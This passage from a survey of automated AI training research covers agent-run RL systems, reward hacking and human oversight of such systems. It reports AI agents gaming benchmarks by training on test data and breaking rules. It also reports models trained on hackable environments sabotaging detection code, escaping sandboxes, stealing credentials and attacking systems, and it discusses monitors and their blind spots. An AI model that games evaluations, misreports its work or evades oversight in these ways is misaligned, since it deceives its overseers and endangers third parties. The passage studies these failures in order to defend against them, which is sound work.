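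The agents' own repair caused one of the 11 failures. After repeated NaN errors, they lowered the learning rate and made several calculations more precise. One of these changes was incompatible with the rest of the program, and the run crashed again. The agents withdrew that change and kept the others. The repair as a whole seems to have worked, since six of the seven NaN failures happened before it and only one in the nine days after. The 11 recoveries took about 14 hours in total, or 4 per cent of the run.

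### Mostly repairs, and no new learning rule

The record of the Qwen3-4B run shows what the agents spent their effort on. In 168 discussions they made 131 proposals for changes.

| Kind of change | Proposed | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Grading and data | 110 | 10 |
| Numerical settings | 12 | 9 |
| Extra reward terms | 5 | 1 |
| New diagnostics | 1 | 0 |
| New learning rule | 3 | 0 |

Most of the agents' work was making sure the model's answers were graded correctly. The agents reread the training problems, found wrong reference answers and repaired the code that extracts an answer from the model's text. Researchers are likely to skimp on this tedious work, and it may be where such agents are most useful.

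It is also hard to credit the improvement in this run to any one change. The agents changed nothing for the first 100 steps, while the score levelled off below 30 per cent. They then repaired the grader, turned on a small entropy bonus, added a penalty of 0.02 for wrong answers that looped, and raised the entropy bonus twice. The score passed its old maximum at step 135 and peaked at step 180, after further repairs and another increase in the bonus. The improvement could be due to the last change before it, to the repaired grader, or to all the changes together. Separating these explanations would require new runs that each leave out one change.

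None of the three proposals for a new learning rule reached training. One failed its checks on ordinary processors, where it stopped having any effect under some conditions. The other two would have given certain words more weight in the update, but the agents chose to adjust the entropy bonus instead because that needed no restart.

Tang's team takes this as a sign that current agents struggle with fundamental innovation. But the procedure also favours caution. The agents rank proposals partly by risk, by how easily the run can return to its earlier state, and by how disruptive an interruption would be, and a new learning rule does badly on all three. The agents may also have been right to decline, since Davis and Recht argue that several popular rules differ mainly in how they weight easy and hard questions.

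### Four other systems

Other teams gave their agents different amounts of control. *LLMZero* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) let agents change only the training settings. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also let them rewrite rewards and the tools that diagnose a run. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) let them change the data and the training code. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left them every research decision except how to measure success.

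| System | Agents may change | Fixed from outside | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMZero | training settings | data and rewards | random search | 58.5% against 55.8% on science questions |
| EvoTrainer | settings, rewards, data selection, diagnostics | test tasks, and human approval of each launch | the same team's best hand-made recipe | 38.16% against 33.77% on software tasks |
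| A-Evolve-Training | data and training code | evaluation and starting code | best human entry in a contest | 0.86 against 0.87 |
| Athanor | data, algorithms and the order of training stages | evaluation, and no help from other models | the developer's own trained version | 48.2 against 47.9 on hidden tests |

LLMZero splits training into stretches and searches for settings for each one. An agent looks at the curves from one stretch, picks a checkpoint to return to and proposes settings for the next. Another agent checks every 15 minutes whether a stretch is still likely to beat the best one so far. It stopped 62 per cent of stretches early. The search can abandon a bad stretch, but it has to train many branches, so each task took between about 4,200 and 10,000 GPU-hours.

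On all four tasks that Fang's team tried, the permitted length of answers and the number of answers per question rose over time along the best path, while the learning rate and the penalty for drift went up and down. Xu's team had seen a similar pattern in the population of language models it trained on logic puzzles. A fixed schedule that only lowers the learning rate could not reproduce this pattern. The gains over simpler searches were moderate. On the science questions, LLMZero's lead over random search was about 14 of 500 test questions, and random search had only eight trials.

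Over the four tasks, LLMZero's fixed routine used $48 worth of language-model calls. A general-purpose agent that planned its own search used $3,545 worth and scored lower on every task. When Fang's team limited LLMZero to eight rounds, about as many as the general agent completed, LLMZero still did at least as well on all four.

EvoTrainer is less autonomous than its table entry suggests, because people approve every training run and confirm which version becomes the new baseline. Its clearest success is on software repair with a 9-billion-parameter model, where it beat the human recipe by 4.39 points (95 per cent interval 2.61 to 6.34). Chen and colleagues trained each version with only one seed, so the interval accounts for random variation in testing but not in training. On the same task with a smaller model, and on competitive programming, the difference between EvoTrainer and the human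 recipe was too small to show which was better.

Part of EvoTrainer's improvement in mathematics came from changes outside the learning process. The agent raised a limit that had been cutting off long answers, and later gave the model a tool for running code, which the model used in about 27 per cent of its test answers.

Some of the changes EvoTrainer tried were disastrous. To encourage shorter attempts at software repair, one version multiplied the mark for correctness by

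$$1-0.3\times\frac{\text{turns used}}{\text{turns allowed}}$$

With the multiplier, the model was giving up after a single turn and solving nothing by step 175. Its average correctness score was still 0.91, higher than at the start, presumably because many tests pass on unchanged code. The model could therefore keep most of the reward by stopping at once. A version without the multiplier continued to work. The run would have looked healthy from the training reward alone, but EvoTrainer also compares versions on separate tasks and examines behaviour such as the number of turns, so it dropped the multiplier. Its checks also exposed a version whose score of 48.80 per cent depended on leaked answers, when its true score was 31.04 per cent.

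A-Evolve-Training trained a 30-billion-parameter model for a logical puzzle contest set by the chipmaker NVIDIA. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same code, which people had prepared and checked. One agent reran the baseline to measure how much results varied by chance, and each of the others tried a different change. The final model scored 0.86 on the public leaderboard, up from 0.80 for the prepared code, and ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries.

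During the third round, the system's internal score rose from 0.84 to 0.93, while the leaderboard score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The agents had been improving results on equation puzzles, which looked like the weakest area but had little effect on the leaderboard score. For the next round, the agent that sets the search policy told the others to stop trying to raise the internal score. The internal score fell to 0.89, and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86.

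Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery by the system. The evidence that the internal score had stopped being useful is fairly strong, but the evidence that the new policy helped is weaker, because it is a single improvement of 0.01 in one campaign. The agents could notice the problem only because they had an outside score to compare with. They consulted the leaderboard after every round, so the final 0.86 is a score that the search had been selecting for.

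Athanor has the most demanding test of the four. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight GPUs, had to turn Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no training in following instructions, into a good general assistant. They worked for 104 hours, at a total cost of about $12,000. On six tests whose scores the agents could request, the model's score rose from 15.9 to 67.3. Zhou and colleagues also used a second set of tests that the agents did not know existed, on which the score rose from 9.2 to 48.2. The assistant version released by Qwen's developers scored 66.5 and 47.9 on the two sets.

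The result on the hidden tests is a sounder measure of the agents' work than a leaderboard they could consult, because they could not select for those tests. It supports a tie with the official version. The agents' model led by 0.3 points, but the official version led by the same margin on the visible tests under the evaluation settings the agents used. The result also comes from a single campaign. The agents combined known methods: supervised training on public examples, reinforcement learning, averaging the weights of several models, and training a model on its own output. They could not call on a stronger model, but they had indirect help from stronger models, which produced much of the public data.

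All four agents settled on the same collection of training data within an hour and tried few alternatives. They were good at spotting answers that were too long or badly formatted but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. Meituan's agents, which had a role devoted to finding such errors, focused mainly on them.

The teams disagree on whether agents should have specialised roles, which that contrast might seem to favour. Shi's team first tried separate agents for data, training and evaluation, found that errors built up as the agents passed work to one another, and switched to identical agents with no memory of earlier rounds. Zhou's team also dropped an earlier design that prescribed more of the procedure. Meituan's agents all watch the same live run, which may make specialisation easier. Nobody has compared the arrangements on the same task with the same language model.

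### Measurements from inside OpenAI

The people who ran these experiments also built the systems they were testing. Reports from OpenAI give some idea of how agents perform in ordinary research work, though OpenAI is also measuring its own tools.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers the tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. The company sorted the tasks by how long a skilled person would need and had an AI classifier judge whether each had succeeded. Success rates generally rose, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a skilled person four to eight hours. The researchers came to use agents much more for monitoring training runs, while high-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output.

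In a later report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

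The high figure for monitoring fits the experience with Meituan's system, but it applies to single tasks, not whole runs. If a long run needed five such tasks, each with an independent 79 per cent chance of success, all five would succeed only 31 per cent of the time. A real run could turn out well more often than that, because a second check may catch what the first missed and some mistakes do no harm.

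The measurements are less certain than the precise percentages imply. The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and if those failed more often than the rest, the true success rate is lower than reported. Task lengths are estimates. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so a rising success rate can partly reflect better choices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own summary that "humans are still central to AI development".

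### Running experiments and inventing methods

Meituan's agents proposed few new learning rules, but their job was to keep a run going. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a direct test of invention from the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to find a new training method that matched the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in a recent paper that the agents' models had never seen. It lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

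*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports a more favourable result for AI on a related skill. The model receives a research problem and designs a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carries out. Across eight tasks, the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach a given score (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

The results are compatible because TasteVal supplies the problem and rewards efficient progress on it, while InnovationEval requires an idea as good as a successful published one. The evidence on invention is much thinner, since InnovationEval has so far used only one method as its target. That target is also demanding, because many of the ideas that human researchers try never lead to a publication.

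## When the search exploits a flawed measure

One of EvoTrainer's software models kept most of its training reward by abandoning tasks after a single turn. This reward hacking was not visible from the training reward alone. An automated search can fail in the same way if the measure it uses to compare configurations leads it to choose one that scores well for the wrong reason.

### How rarely a substitute measure is safe

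People can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they train on a *proxy*, a substitute that is easier to calculate. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of how this can go wrong. Let $J_{\text{true}}$ be a policy's expected return under the reward the designer really cares about, and $J_{\text{proxy}}$ its expected return under the substitute. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

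$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Changing from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true return.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth one point. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. If the designer rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists as long as the robot always cleans the same rooms. A reversal becomes possible if the robot can also act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, with a 50% chance each day, averages 0.5 points under both rewards. One that cleans only the kitchen, every day, earns nothing under the proxy and one point under the true reward, so the proxy ranks it lower even though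 its true reward is higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for almost any proxy reward, a change of policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, the only exceptions are when the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives all policies the same return. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness.

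Finite lists of policies are an exception. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, there is an imperfect proxy that never reverses the true order. An outer loop that trains and compares 121 Ants chooses from a finite list, so a harmless measure exists in principle. But nobody knows the list until training ends, so the measure someone wrote beforehand may not be harmless.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse's team acknowledges. It counts tiny reversals, and reversals between policies that training would never reach, so a hackable proxy may cause no trouble in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. Under this test, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*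 (2025) uses this test to prove a guarantee for rewards repaired by its method. The looser test is closer to what a user of AutoRL needs to know, which is whether the search has produced a worse policy than the one they already had.

### Larger networks, worse traffic

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured how often flawed proxy rewards cause harm as agents become more capable. They wrote nine such proxies for four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They then varied the size of the agents' networks by factors of 100 to 10,000, and in some tests the length of training, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations. As the agents became more capable, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a certain network size.

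In one traffic simulation, networks controlling a car were rewarded for high average traffic speed as a proxy for the true goal of short journeys. Smaller networks merged the car from a ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the highway traffic no longer had to slow down, but it left people stuck on the ramp.

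Greater capability was not always harmful. In the Atari game, agents trained on a proxy that rewarded survival and penalised shooting also got better at the real game as their networks grew. But the failures occurred even though the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most of the nine cases. Pan and colleagues varied network size and training length by hand, while AutoRL searches routinely tune both. If the traffic search had used average speed as its outer measure, it would have selected the larger network as an apparent improvement.

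### The outer loop as a second place for the failure

A separate outer measure $F$ gives some protection against a flawed training reward. A policy that exploits the reward without doing the task should score badly on $F$, and the search will drop it. This gives AutoRL an advantage over a person who writes one reward and judges the policy only by that reward.

When the flaw is in $F$, selection instead favours configurations that exploit it. This can happen even if the inner loop doesn't train on $F$, because some configurations may happen to produce behaviour that $F$ overrates, and the outer loop will select them.

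An early warning came from work on automatic tuning. *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that automatic search did much better than human experts. According to Skalse and colleagues, one of the paper's agents learned to cartwheel on the HalfCheetah task, beating earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

Suppose that 2 per cent of the configurations in a search space exploit a flaw in the grader used as $F$, and that each of them outscores every honest configuration. After $n$ random trials, the chance that the search has met at least one is

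$$1-0.98^{\,n}$$

| Trials | Chance of meeting an exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 200 | 98% |

If a search comes across any exploits, it will select one, because exploits have the highest scores. At the same invented rate, there would be a 91 per cent chance of at least one exploit among the 121 designs in the last round of FARL's Ant search. A guided search could find an exploit faster than a random one, since Bayesian optimisation tries designs similar to those that scored well and evolutionary search copies them. A language model that proposes mostly sensible designs might take longer. Stopping after 20 trials gives crude protection, and Skalse's team lists limits on optimisation among the few general defences, but a shorter search also finds worse legitimate configurations.

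Running more seeds is the usual remedy when a configuration wins by luck, but it only reduces noise and does not correct a flawed measure. In the earlier example, 50 configurations each had a true score of 100, with a standard deviation of 20 between runs. Suppose one of them is instead an exploit that averages 150 on the measure and does nothing useful. With one seed each, the best of the other 49 appears to score about 145, and the exploit wins roughly six times in ten. With 20 seeds each, the best of the others falls to about 110 while the exploit stays near 150, so the exploit wins practically every time. Retraining the exploit on new seeds would again produce a score near 150.

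### Agents that gamed the task of improving a model

Agents can also look for such flaws deliberately. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent an untuned language model, one benchmark to improve on, a single GPU and ten hours. Four models and seven benchmarks made 28 tasks. The agent could use any data and any training method, but it was not allowed to train on the test questions, alter the evaluation code or submit a different model. Another language model inspected the code and data for cheating, and any run it flagged received the untuned model's score.

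When the team extended the evaluation to more agents, this judge raised 23 flags for contaminated training data, spread over five agents:

- MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 questions of GPQA, a science benchmark, repeated ten times. A comment in its code gave overfitting as the purpose.
- Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data, and in one case changed the names of the functions while leaving everything else the same.
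- Kimi K2.5 wrote training examples to match the themes and marking criteria of a health benchmark. On another task its own training kept failing, and it handed in the developer's finished model.

In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a different rule, which banned using OpenAI's paid interface to generate training data. The model wrote down this rule about two and a half hours into the run but broke it at about hour seven. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in its working context by then.

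Some cases are harder to classify. Opus 4.6 studied which test questions its model was getting wrong and wrote training examples for those kinds of failure. Engineers do something similar when they debug a model, although they should use questions that aren't in the final test.

Opus 4.6 had both the highest average score (23.2 per cent) and the most flags (12 in 84 runs). Rank's team takes this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for that is thin, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came a close second with 21.6 per cent and had no flags. Eight of Opus 4.6's 12 flags also came from a single programming test, HumanEval, which it attempted only 12 times. Still, its overall flag rate was 14 per cent, seven times the rate in the invented example. If runs were independent, someone who launched 20 of them to keep the best would have a 95 per cent chance of including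 at least one contaminated run.

These scores were far below the 51.1 per cent of the developers' own tuned models, but agents have improved since. The best agent in the later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reached 27.9 per cent. In *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.48 per cent on one of the four models, compared with 44.81 for the developer's version, but it beat that version on calling software functions, by 93.5 to 84. An agent can achieve a narrow win like this without cheating, because it trains the model for one test while the developer trains for general use. As such wins become common, a surprisingly high score will be less useful as a sign of cheating.

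### When the model learns to cheat

The agents that cheated in PostTrainBench were not learning from their cheating, but a model that is rewarded for cheating during training may learn to cheat more generally.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents or instructions describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other settings. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. Ordinary safety training on conversations restored good behaviour in conversations but not when the model worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable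 in that setting largely stopped the wider misbehaviour, but not the cheating.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, ran a larger version at Anthropic. They trained a model of the company's Opus class on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on making bioweapons when a grader rewarded that. In one simulation, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset but stopped for ethical reasons, and it went on to attack anyway.

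The model never made an unauthorised attack before this training, so Qi and colleagues consider reward hacking a plausible cause. But this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of cheating from the effect of much more reinforcement learning. They also chose the environments for their flaws, so the result shows what could happen if a developer did little to prevent hacking, and normal training should be less extreme. The model seemed well behaved when no grader was in view, and they found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research.

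In an outer loop, a flawed grader can therefore do more than inflate scores. If the search keeps the environments and graders that produce the highest scores, it may keep the ones that teach a model to cheat.

### Held-out measures

The most common safeguard is a second measure that the search cannot access, like the hidden tests that Zhou's team used for Athanor. It catches a configuration that has adapted to the particular questions or opponents in $F$, but not a flaw that both measures share.

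*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which a Meta research agent writes sets of difficult tasks for other AI agents. The outer measure is how badly those agents do, so impossible tasks would score best. To prevent this, a language model reviews each version for qualities such as correctness and feasibility, and only a version that passes every review can be the starting point for the next.

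In one run, the fifth version lowered the main solver's average to 47.4 points, the lowest so far, but failed the feasibility review. The search went back to the third version, and by the eighth round it had found a version that passed every review and lowered the average to 43.5. A search that selected by score alone would have built on the fifth version.

The team also tried the finished tasks on a model not used in the search, and it scored 39.1, so the tasks were difficult for more than just the search's own solvers. This is little evidence that they were fair, because a new model would also fail an impossible task. The reviews address fairness, but the reviewer was the same language model that wrote the tasks, and it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

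A held-out measure also stops being an independent check once people or agents use it to choose between configurations. It has then become part of $F$, as the contest leaderboard did for A-Evolve-Training.

### Monitors and repaired graders

Another approach is to examine how a score came about. Li's team at Meta built HackBench to test whether language models can find the cheating in records of AI research. Of its 169 records, 41 contain cheating that occurred naturally and 128 contain cheating that the researchers planted. A typical record has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of the cheating.

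The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of cheating commands it found with the share of the commands it flagged that were in fact cheating. Every record contains cheating, so the score doesn't show how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent. The researchers also noticed that agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly forbade it. A ban takes almost no effort and is worth including, but some agents in PostTrainBench cheated despite having one in their instructions.

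Even a much better monitor would probably miss an exploit in a long search. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of the exploits in the earlier example, so that only 0.2 per cent of trials contain an undetected one. After 200 trials, the chance of at least one undetected exploit is 33 per cent, the same as after 20 trials with no monitor. After 2,000 trials, it is back to 98 per cent. If the exploits the monitor misses have something in common, the search will end up selecting for that kind of exploit.

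A developer can also use the monitor during training. *Steering RL Training* reports that even inaccurate monitors reduced reward hacking, and that penalising suspicious answers worked better than screening them out. But less accurate monitors made the model worse at coding, especially when suspicious answers were penalised, and some models learned to exploit the monitor's flaws.

Repairing the grader removes the flaw itself. Many of the repairs that Meituan's agents made were to how the grader matched answers. A grader that rejects correct answers holds the score down, and a stalled or falling score is one of the signals that start a discussion among the agents. A grader that accepts wrong answers raises the training reward, so there may be no drop in any score to prompt a closer look, though one of the agents reads samples of the model's answers and might notice. The fixed evaluation protocol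 that Tang and colleagues use prevents the agents from making the test easier, but also from repairing a mistake in it.

In a related check, FARL's language model examines whether a higher training reward goes with better task performance. This can expose a bad reward program but not a bad evaluator, because Jin and colleagues define task performance by the fixed evaluator.

### Several objectives at once

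A search can also use more than one outer measure. *Multi-objective* search keeps a configuration unless another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The configurations it keeps form the *Pareto front*. A second measure would have revealed the loss of general knowledge in the run that Codex supervised.

But a second measure does not by itself remove an exploit. Take three invented models with these scores:

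| Model | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 58 |
| B | 37 | 60 |
| C, which exploits the mathematics grader | 90 | 30 |

All three are on the front. C is there because no candidate scores higher on mathematics, and an exploit with the highest score on a flawed measure will always stay on the front in the same way. Somebody has to reject it by hand or set a minimum score in advance. A minimum of 55 for general knowledge would remove C, but not another exploit that left general knowledge at 58. Each added measure also needs checking for flaws, and using many measures tends to leave many candidates on the front to choose from.

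### Trying only settings predicted to be safe

All of these checks come after a configuration has run, which is too late if a single bad trial can break a robot. *SafeOpt*, a form of Bayesian optimisation, tries only settings that it predicts will meet a safety limit. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), where the limit applied to the performance score itself. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig extended it to limits on separate safety measures in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) and tested it on a flying robot.

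From the trials so far, a statistical model predicts the safety measure for each setting $\theta$ as $\mu(\theta)$, with an uncertainty $\sigma(\theta)$. In the simplest version, SafeOpt may try a setting only if

$$\mu(\theta)-\beta\,\sigma(\theta)\ge h$$

where $h$ is the safety limit and $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. The search then works like this:

1. A person supplies at least one setting known to be safe.
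2. The program fits the model and lists every setting whose pessimistic prediction meets the limit.
3. From that list it keeps the settings that might turn out to be the best, and those near the edge whose results could prove further settings safe.
4. It tries the one with the most uncertain prediction, and returns to step 2.

Suppose a real four-legged robot must keep its torso at least 20 centimetres above the ground, and the setting being tuned is its target speed. A speed of 0.5 metres per second is known to be safe. At 0.7, the model predicts a lowest height of 27 centimetres, give or take 4, so the pessimistic figure is 23 and SafeOpt may try it. At 1.0, the prediction is 25, give or take 9. The robot would probably be fine, but the pessimistic figure is 16, so SafeOpt doesn't allow the trial. If the test at 0.7 goes well, the prediction for 1.0 might change to 26, give or take 5. The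 pessimistic figure would then be 21, and SafeOpt could try the faster speed.

SafeOpt will never try an unsafe setting, with a probability that the user chooses beforehand. This guarantee holds only if the search starts from a safe setting, the measurement errors are of a known kind, and safety changes smoothly from one setting to the next, no faster than the user assumed. Smoothness is doubtful for reinforcement learning, because Becktepe's team found abrupt changes with DQN. The safety measure also has to cover the whole training run as well as the final policy, because an agent passes through many policies as it learns, and a robot can fall over many times before it finds a safe gait. Rewards written as programs are harder still to handle, because there is no obvious way to measure how far apart two programs are.

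SafeOpt can also miss a better setting if the only way to reach it is through unsafe ones, which is a reasonable tradeoff for caution. A faulty safety measure is a more serious problem. If the height sensor reads ten centimetres too high, the program will expand step by step into settings that damage the robot, even though every reading meets the limit.

### Harms that nobody measures

A correct sensor has a similar limitation. If the robot's fastest safe gait wears out its knees, a search that records only speed and torso height can still select it. Adding a measure of wear is easy once somebody has thought of it. Hidden tests, second objectives and safety limits also require somebody to anticipate the problem, and a monitor needs at least a rough definition of what counts as wrong.

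Qi's team found it very difficult to tell from normal behavioural tests that the cheating model they had trained was misaligned, even though they were looking for problems. A search with those tests among its outer measures might well have kept the model. The attacks came to light in simulations. The researchers had modelled at least two of these on real incidents, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, Hugging Face and OpenAI, in which AI agents had done something similar.

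## Which decisions stay with people, and how they are checked

A hidden test or a safety limit helps only if somebody chose it well and can stop a run that fails it. The table compares who makes seven such decisions in four of the systems described above and under OpenAI's published rules for its most advanced training runs.

| Decision | Eureka | FARL | Meituan's AutoRL system | EvoTrainer | OpenAI's stated practice |
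|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | user | user | researchers | researchers | researchers |
| Outer measure | user | user | researchers | researchers | researchers |
| Search range | user | user sets access rules and budget | researchers list the permitted changes | agent, starting from researchers' playbooks | researchers, with help from agents |
| Reward edits | GPT-4 | language model | agents propose, Orchestrator approves | agent proposes, person approves the run | staff tune graders, agents repair faulty tasks |
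| Data | user's simulator | user's simulator | researchers supply it, agents may filter it | researchers supply it, agent may filter it | software and staff review it |
| Launch | user starts the search, program starts each run | user starts the search, program starts each run | Orchestrator | agent drafts, person approves | staff, unless a senior reviewer vetoes |
| Stop | after a set number of rounds | program, under the user's rules | Orchestrator, within the budget | person confirms which versions to drop | staff on call, or automatic |

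The first three entries for OpenAI are less certain than the others because they are based on the company's reports about its own research, in which agents did little high-level planning.

In all four research systems, people set the goal and the outer measure, and a language model writes the changes to the reward. The systems differ most in how much follows from a single human decision. Starting one Eureka search authorises 80 training runs, each with a reward that nobody has read. In EvoTrainer, by Chen and colleagues, a person approves every launch. In Meituan's system, the Orchestrator, itself a language-model agent, launches the run, stops it and approves changes to the reward. Tang and colleagues still require researchers to agree before the agents can change the objective, use new sources of data or spend money on a further stage of training.

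### Better records and earlier repairs

One reason to think automation improves judgement is that people often handle these decisions poorly without it. Papers often don't report how their authors found the settings, and many participants in Booth's study discarded a reward that could have worked much better than the one they submitted.

Automated systems can keep a much fuller record. In Meituan's system, every proposal has to include the problem, a suspected cause, the exact change, its expected effect and any open questions. The final recommendation includes the views of agents that disagreed. Before approving a change, the Orchestrator checks that there is an earlier measurement for comparison, and afterwards it confirms that the running program is using the new version. EvoTrainer stores each version's settings and code changes, and the decision to keep or drop it. By default it changes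 one thing at a time, and it has to record a reason for changing several together.

Such a record can explain choices that would otherwise look arbitrary. EvoTrainer's final reward for software repair was

$$r=C+0.1\,I+0.1\,S+0.15\,T$$

Here $C$ is the mark for passing hidden tests, and $I$ is the mark another model gives for following instructions. $S$ rewards searching the code before editing it, and $T$ rewards running tests after an edit. In an earlier version, $S$ and $T$ both had a weight of 0.1, so an attempt that searched but did not test could earn as much as one that tested but did not search. The learning rule, a form of GRPO, gets no training signal from a group of equal rewards. Chen and colleagues report that such ties were common and that the agent made the weights unequal to avoid them.

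A reviewer can follow that reasoning and see its limits. Raising the weight of $S$ would have broken the same ties, so the need to break them is a good reason for unequal weights, but not for making testing worth 50 per cent more than searching. Many software engineers would agree with that preference, but they would need a different argument for it.

It is only partly true that automated systems use evidence to compare their choices. Meituan's agents mostly compare scores before and after a change in a single run, and Chen's team trained each version with one random seed. An engineer who kept an equally careful log would get some of the same benefit without automation.

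Anyone can rerun the search program, but it may not find as good a design again, as the repeated LiMEN searches showed. The record is therefore more useful for repeating the final training than for finding the same design.

The evidence is strongest for agents' ability to find faults in graders. Meituan's agents began repairing a crude grader within the first few steps of training, but such agents are less likely to notice when a grader is too lenient.

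Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automating AI research could also help oversight in some ways. AI systems leave logs and written reasoning that can make their work easier to audit than a person's. A company can also monitor an agent continuously, which its staff would not accept for themselves. Automating routine work could leave researchers more time for oversight, though Chan and colleagues concede that researchers may instead use that time to make models more capable.

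A detailed log can still describe a change incorrectly. GPT-4 described one of its Eureka reward terms as a penalty for spinning too fast, but the code reduced the penalty as the speed rose. Meituan's Orchestrator approves changes and records them, so if it misinterprets a change, the record may contain the same mistake. Reviewers therefore need the code and the raw outputs as well as the agents' account of them.

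### Fewer readers and routine approval

The opposing argument is that people's values still shape an automated system, but through choices that few people examine. Suppose a team automates the search for a delivery robot's reward, scores each candidate by deliveries per hour, and lets the penalty for passing close to a pedestrian range from 0 to 1. The search will probably choose a penalty near 0, unless close passes also slow the robot down. The team can then report that an impartial search found the best value, even though the team largely determined that value by leaving pedestrians out of the score and allowing a penalty of 0.

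A person who writes the reward by hand can make the same mistake, but a colleague can see the penalty they chose and ask them about it. When a search sets the penalty, the colleague has to know to ask about the search range and the outer measure instead.

Fewer people may also read what the model produces. In Meituan's system, one agent reads the answers that a researcher would otherwise sample. A researcher could read the agents' discussions instead, but reading all 168 from the main run would take 28 hours at ten minutes each. Reading only the discussions of the 20 adopted changes would take a little over three hours, but would miss any necessary repair that the agents had rejected.

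Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less of the work themselves could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge similarly argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that industrial plant operators who only monitor a process lose practice in the skills they need when they must take over.

Experiments on monitoring support the concern about routine approval. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system checked for engine faults. People missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They had little trouble catching failures when watching for faults was their only task. Reviewing a training run is very different from watching a gauge, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but a researcher who supervises several agents between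 other tasks has to divide their attention in a similar way.

EvoTrainer's rules require a person to approve every training run, so somebody presumably approved the reward that taught a model to abandon software tasks after one turn. The approver may have thought the idea worth trying, and a failed experiment on a small model does little harm. Still, the approval did not prevent the fault, which later checks on the model's behaviour exposed.

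OpenAI's researchers reported that people were still stepping in on many of the longer tasks in the first half of 2026, which suggests that approval has not yet become a formality there. But agents are completing more tasks without help, and people who rarely need to correct a system have less reason to watch it closely.

A company can't tell from its approval record whether its reviewers still read the launch requests. If 2 of every 100 requests contain a serious fault, a reviewer who approves all of them unread will be right 98 times. Planting ten requests with known faults would be a better test. If the reviewer caught three, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. With so few requests, the company would have to repeat the test before relying on the result.

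On this evidence, automation helps most with errors that someone can check against a right answer, such as a misread fraction. It helps much less with deciding what the measure should include, where the concern about hidden judgement is justified.

### OpenAI stops training

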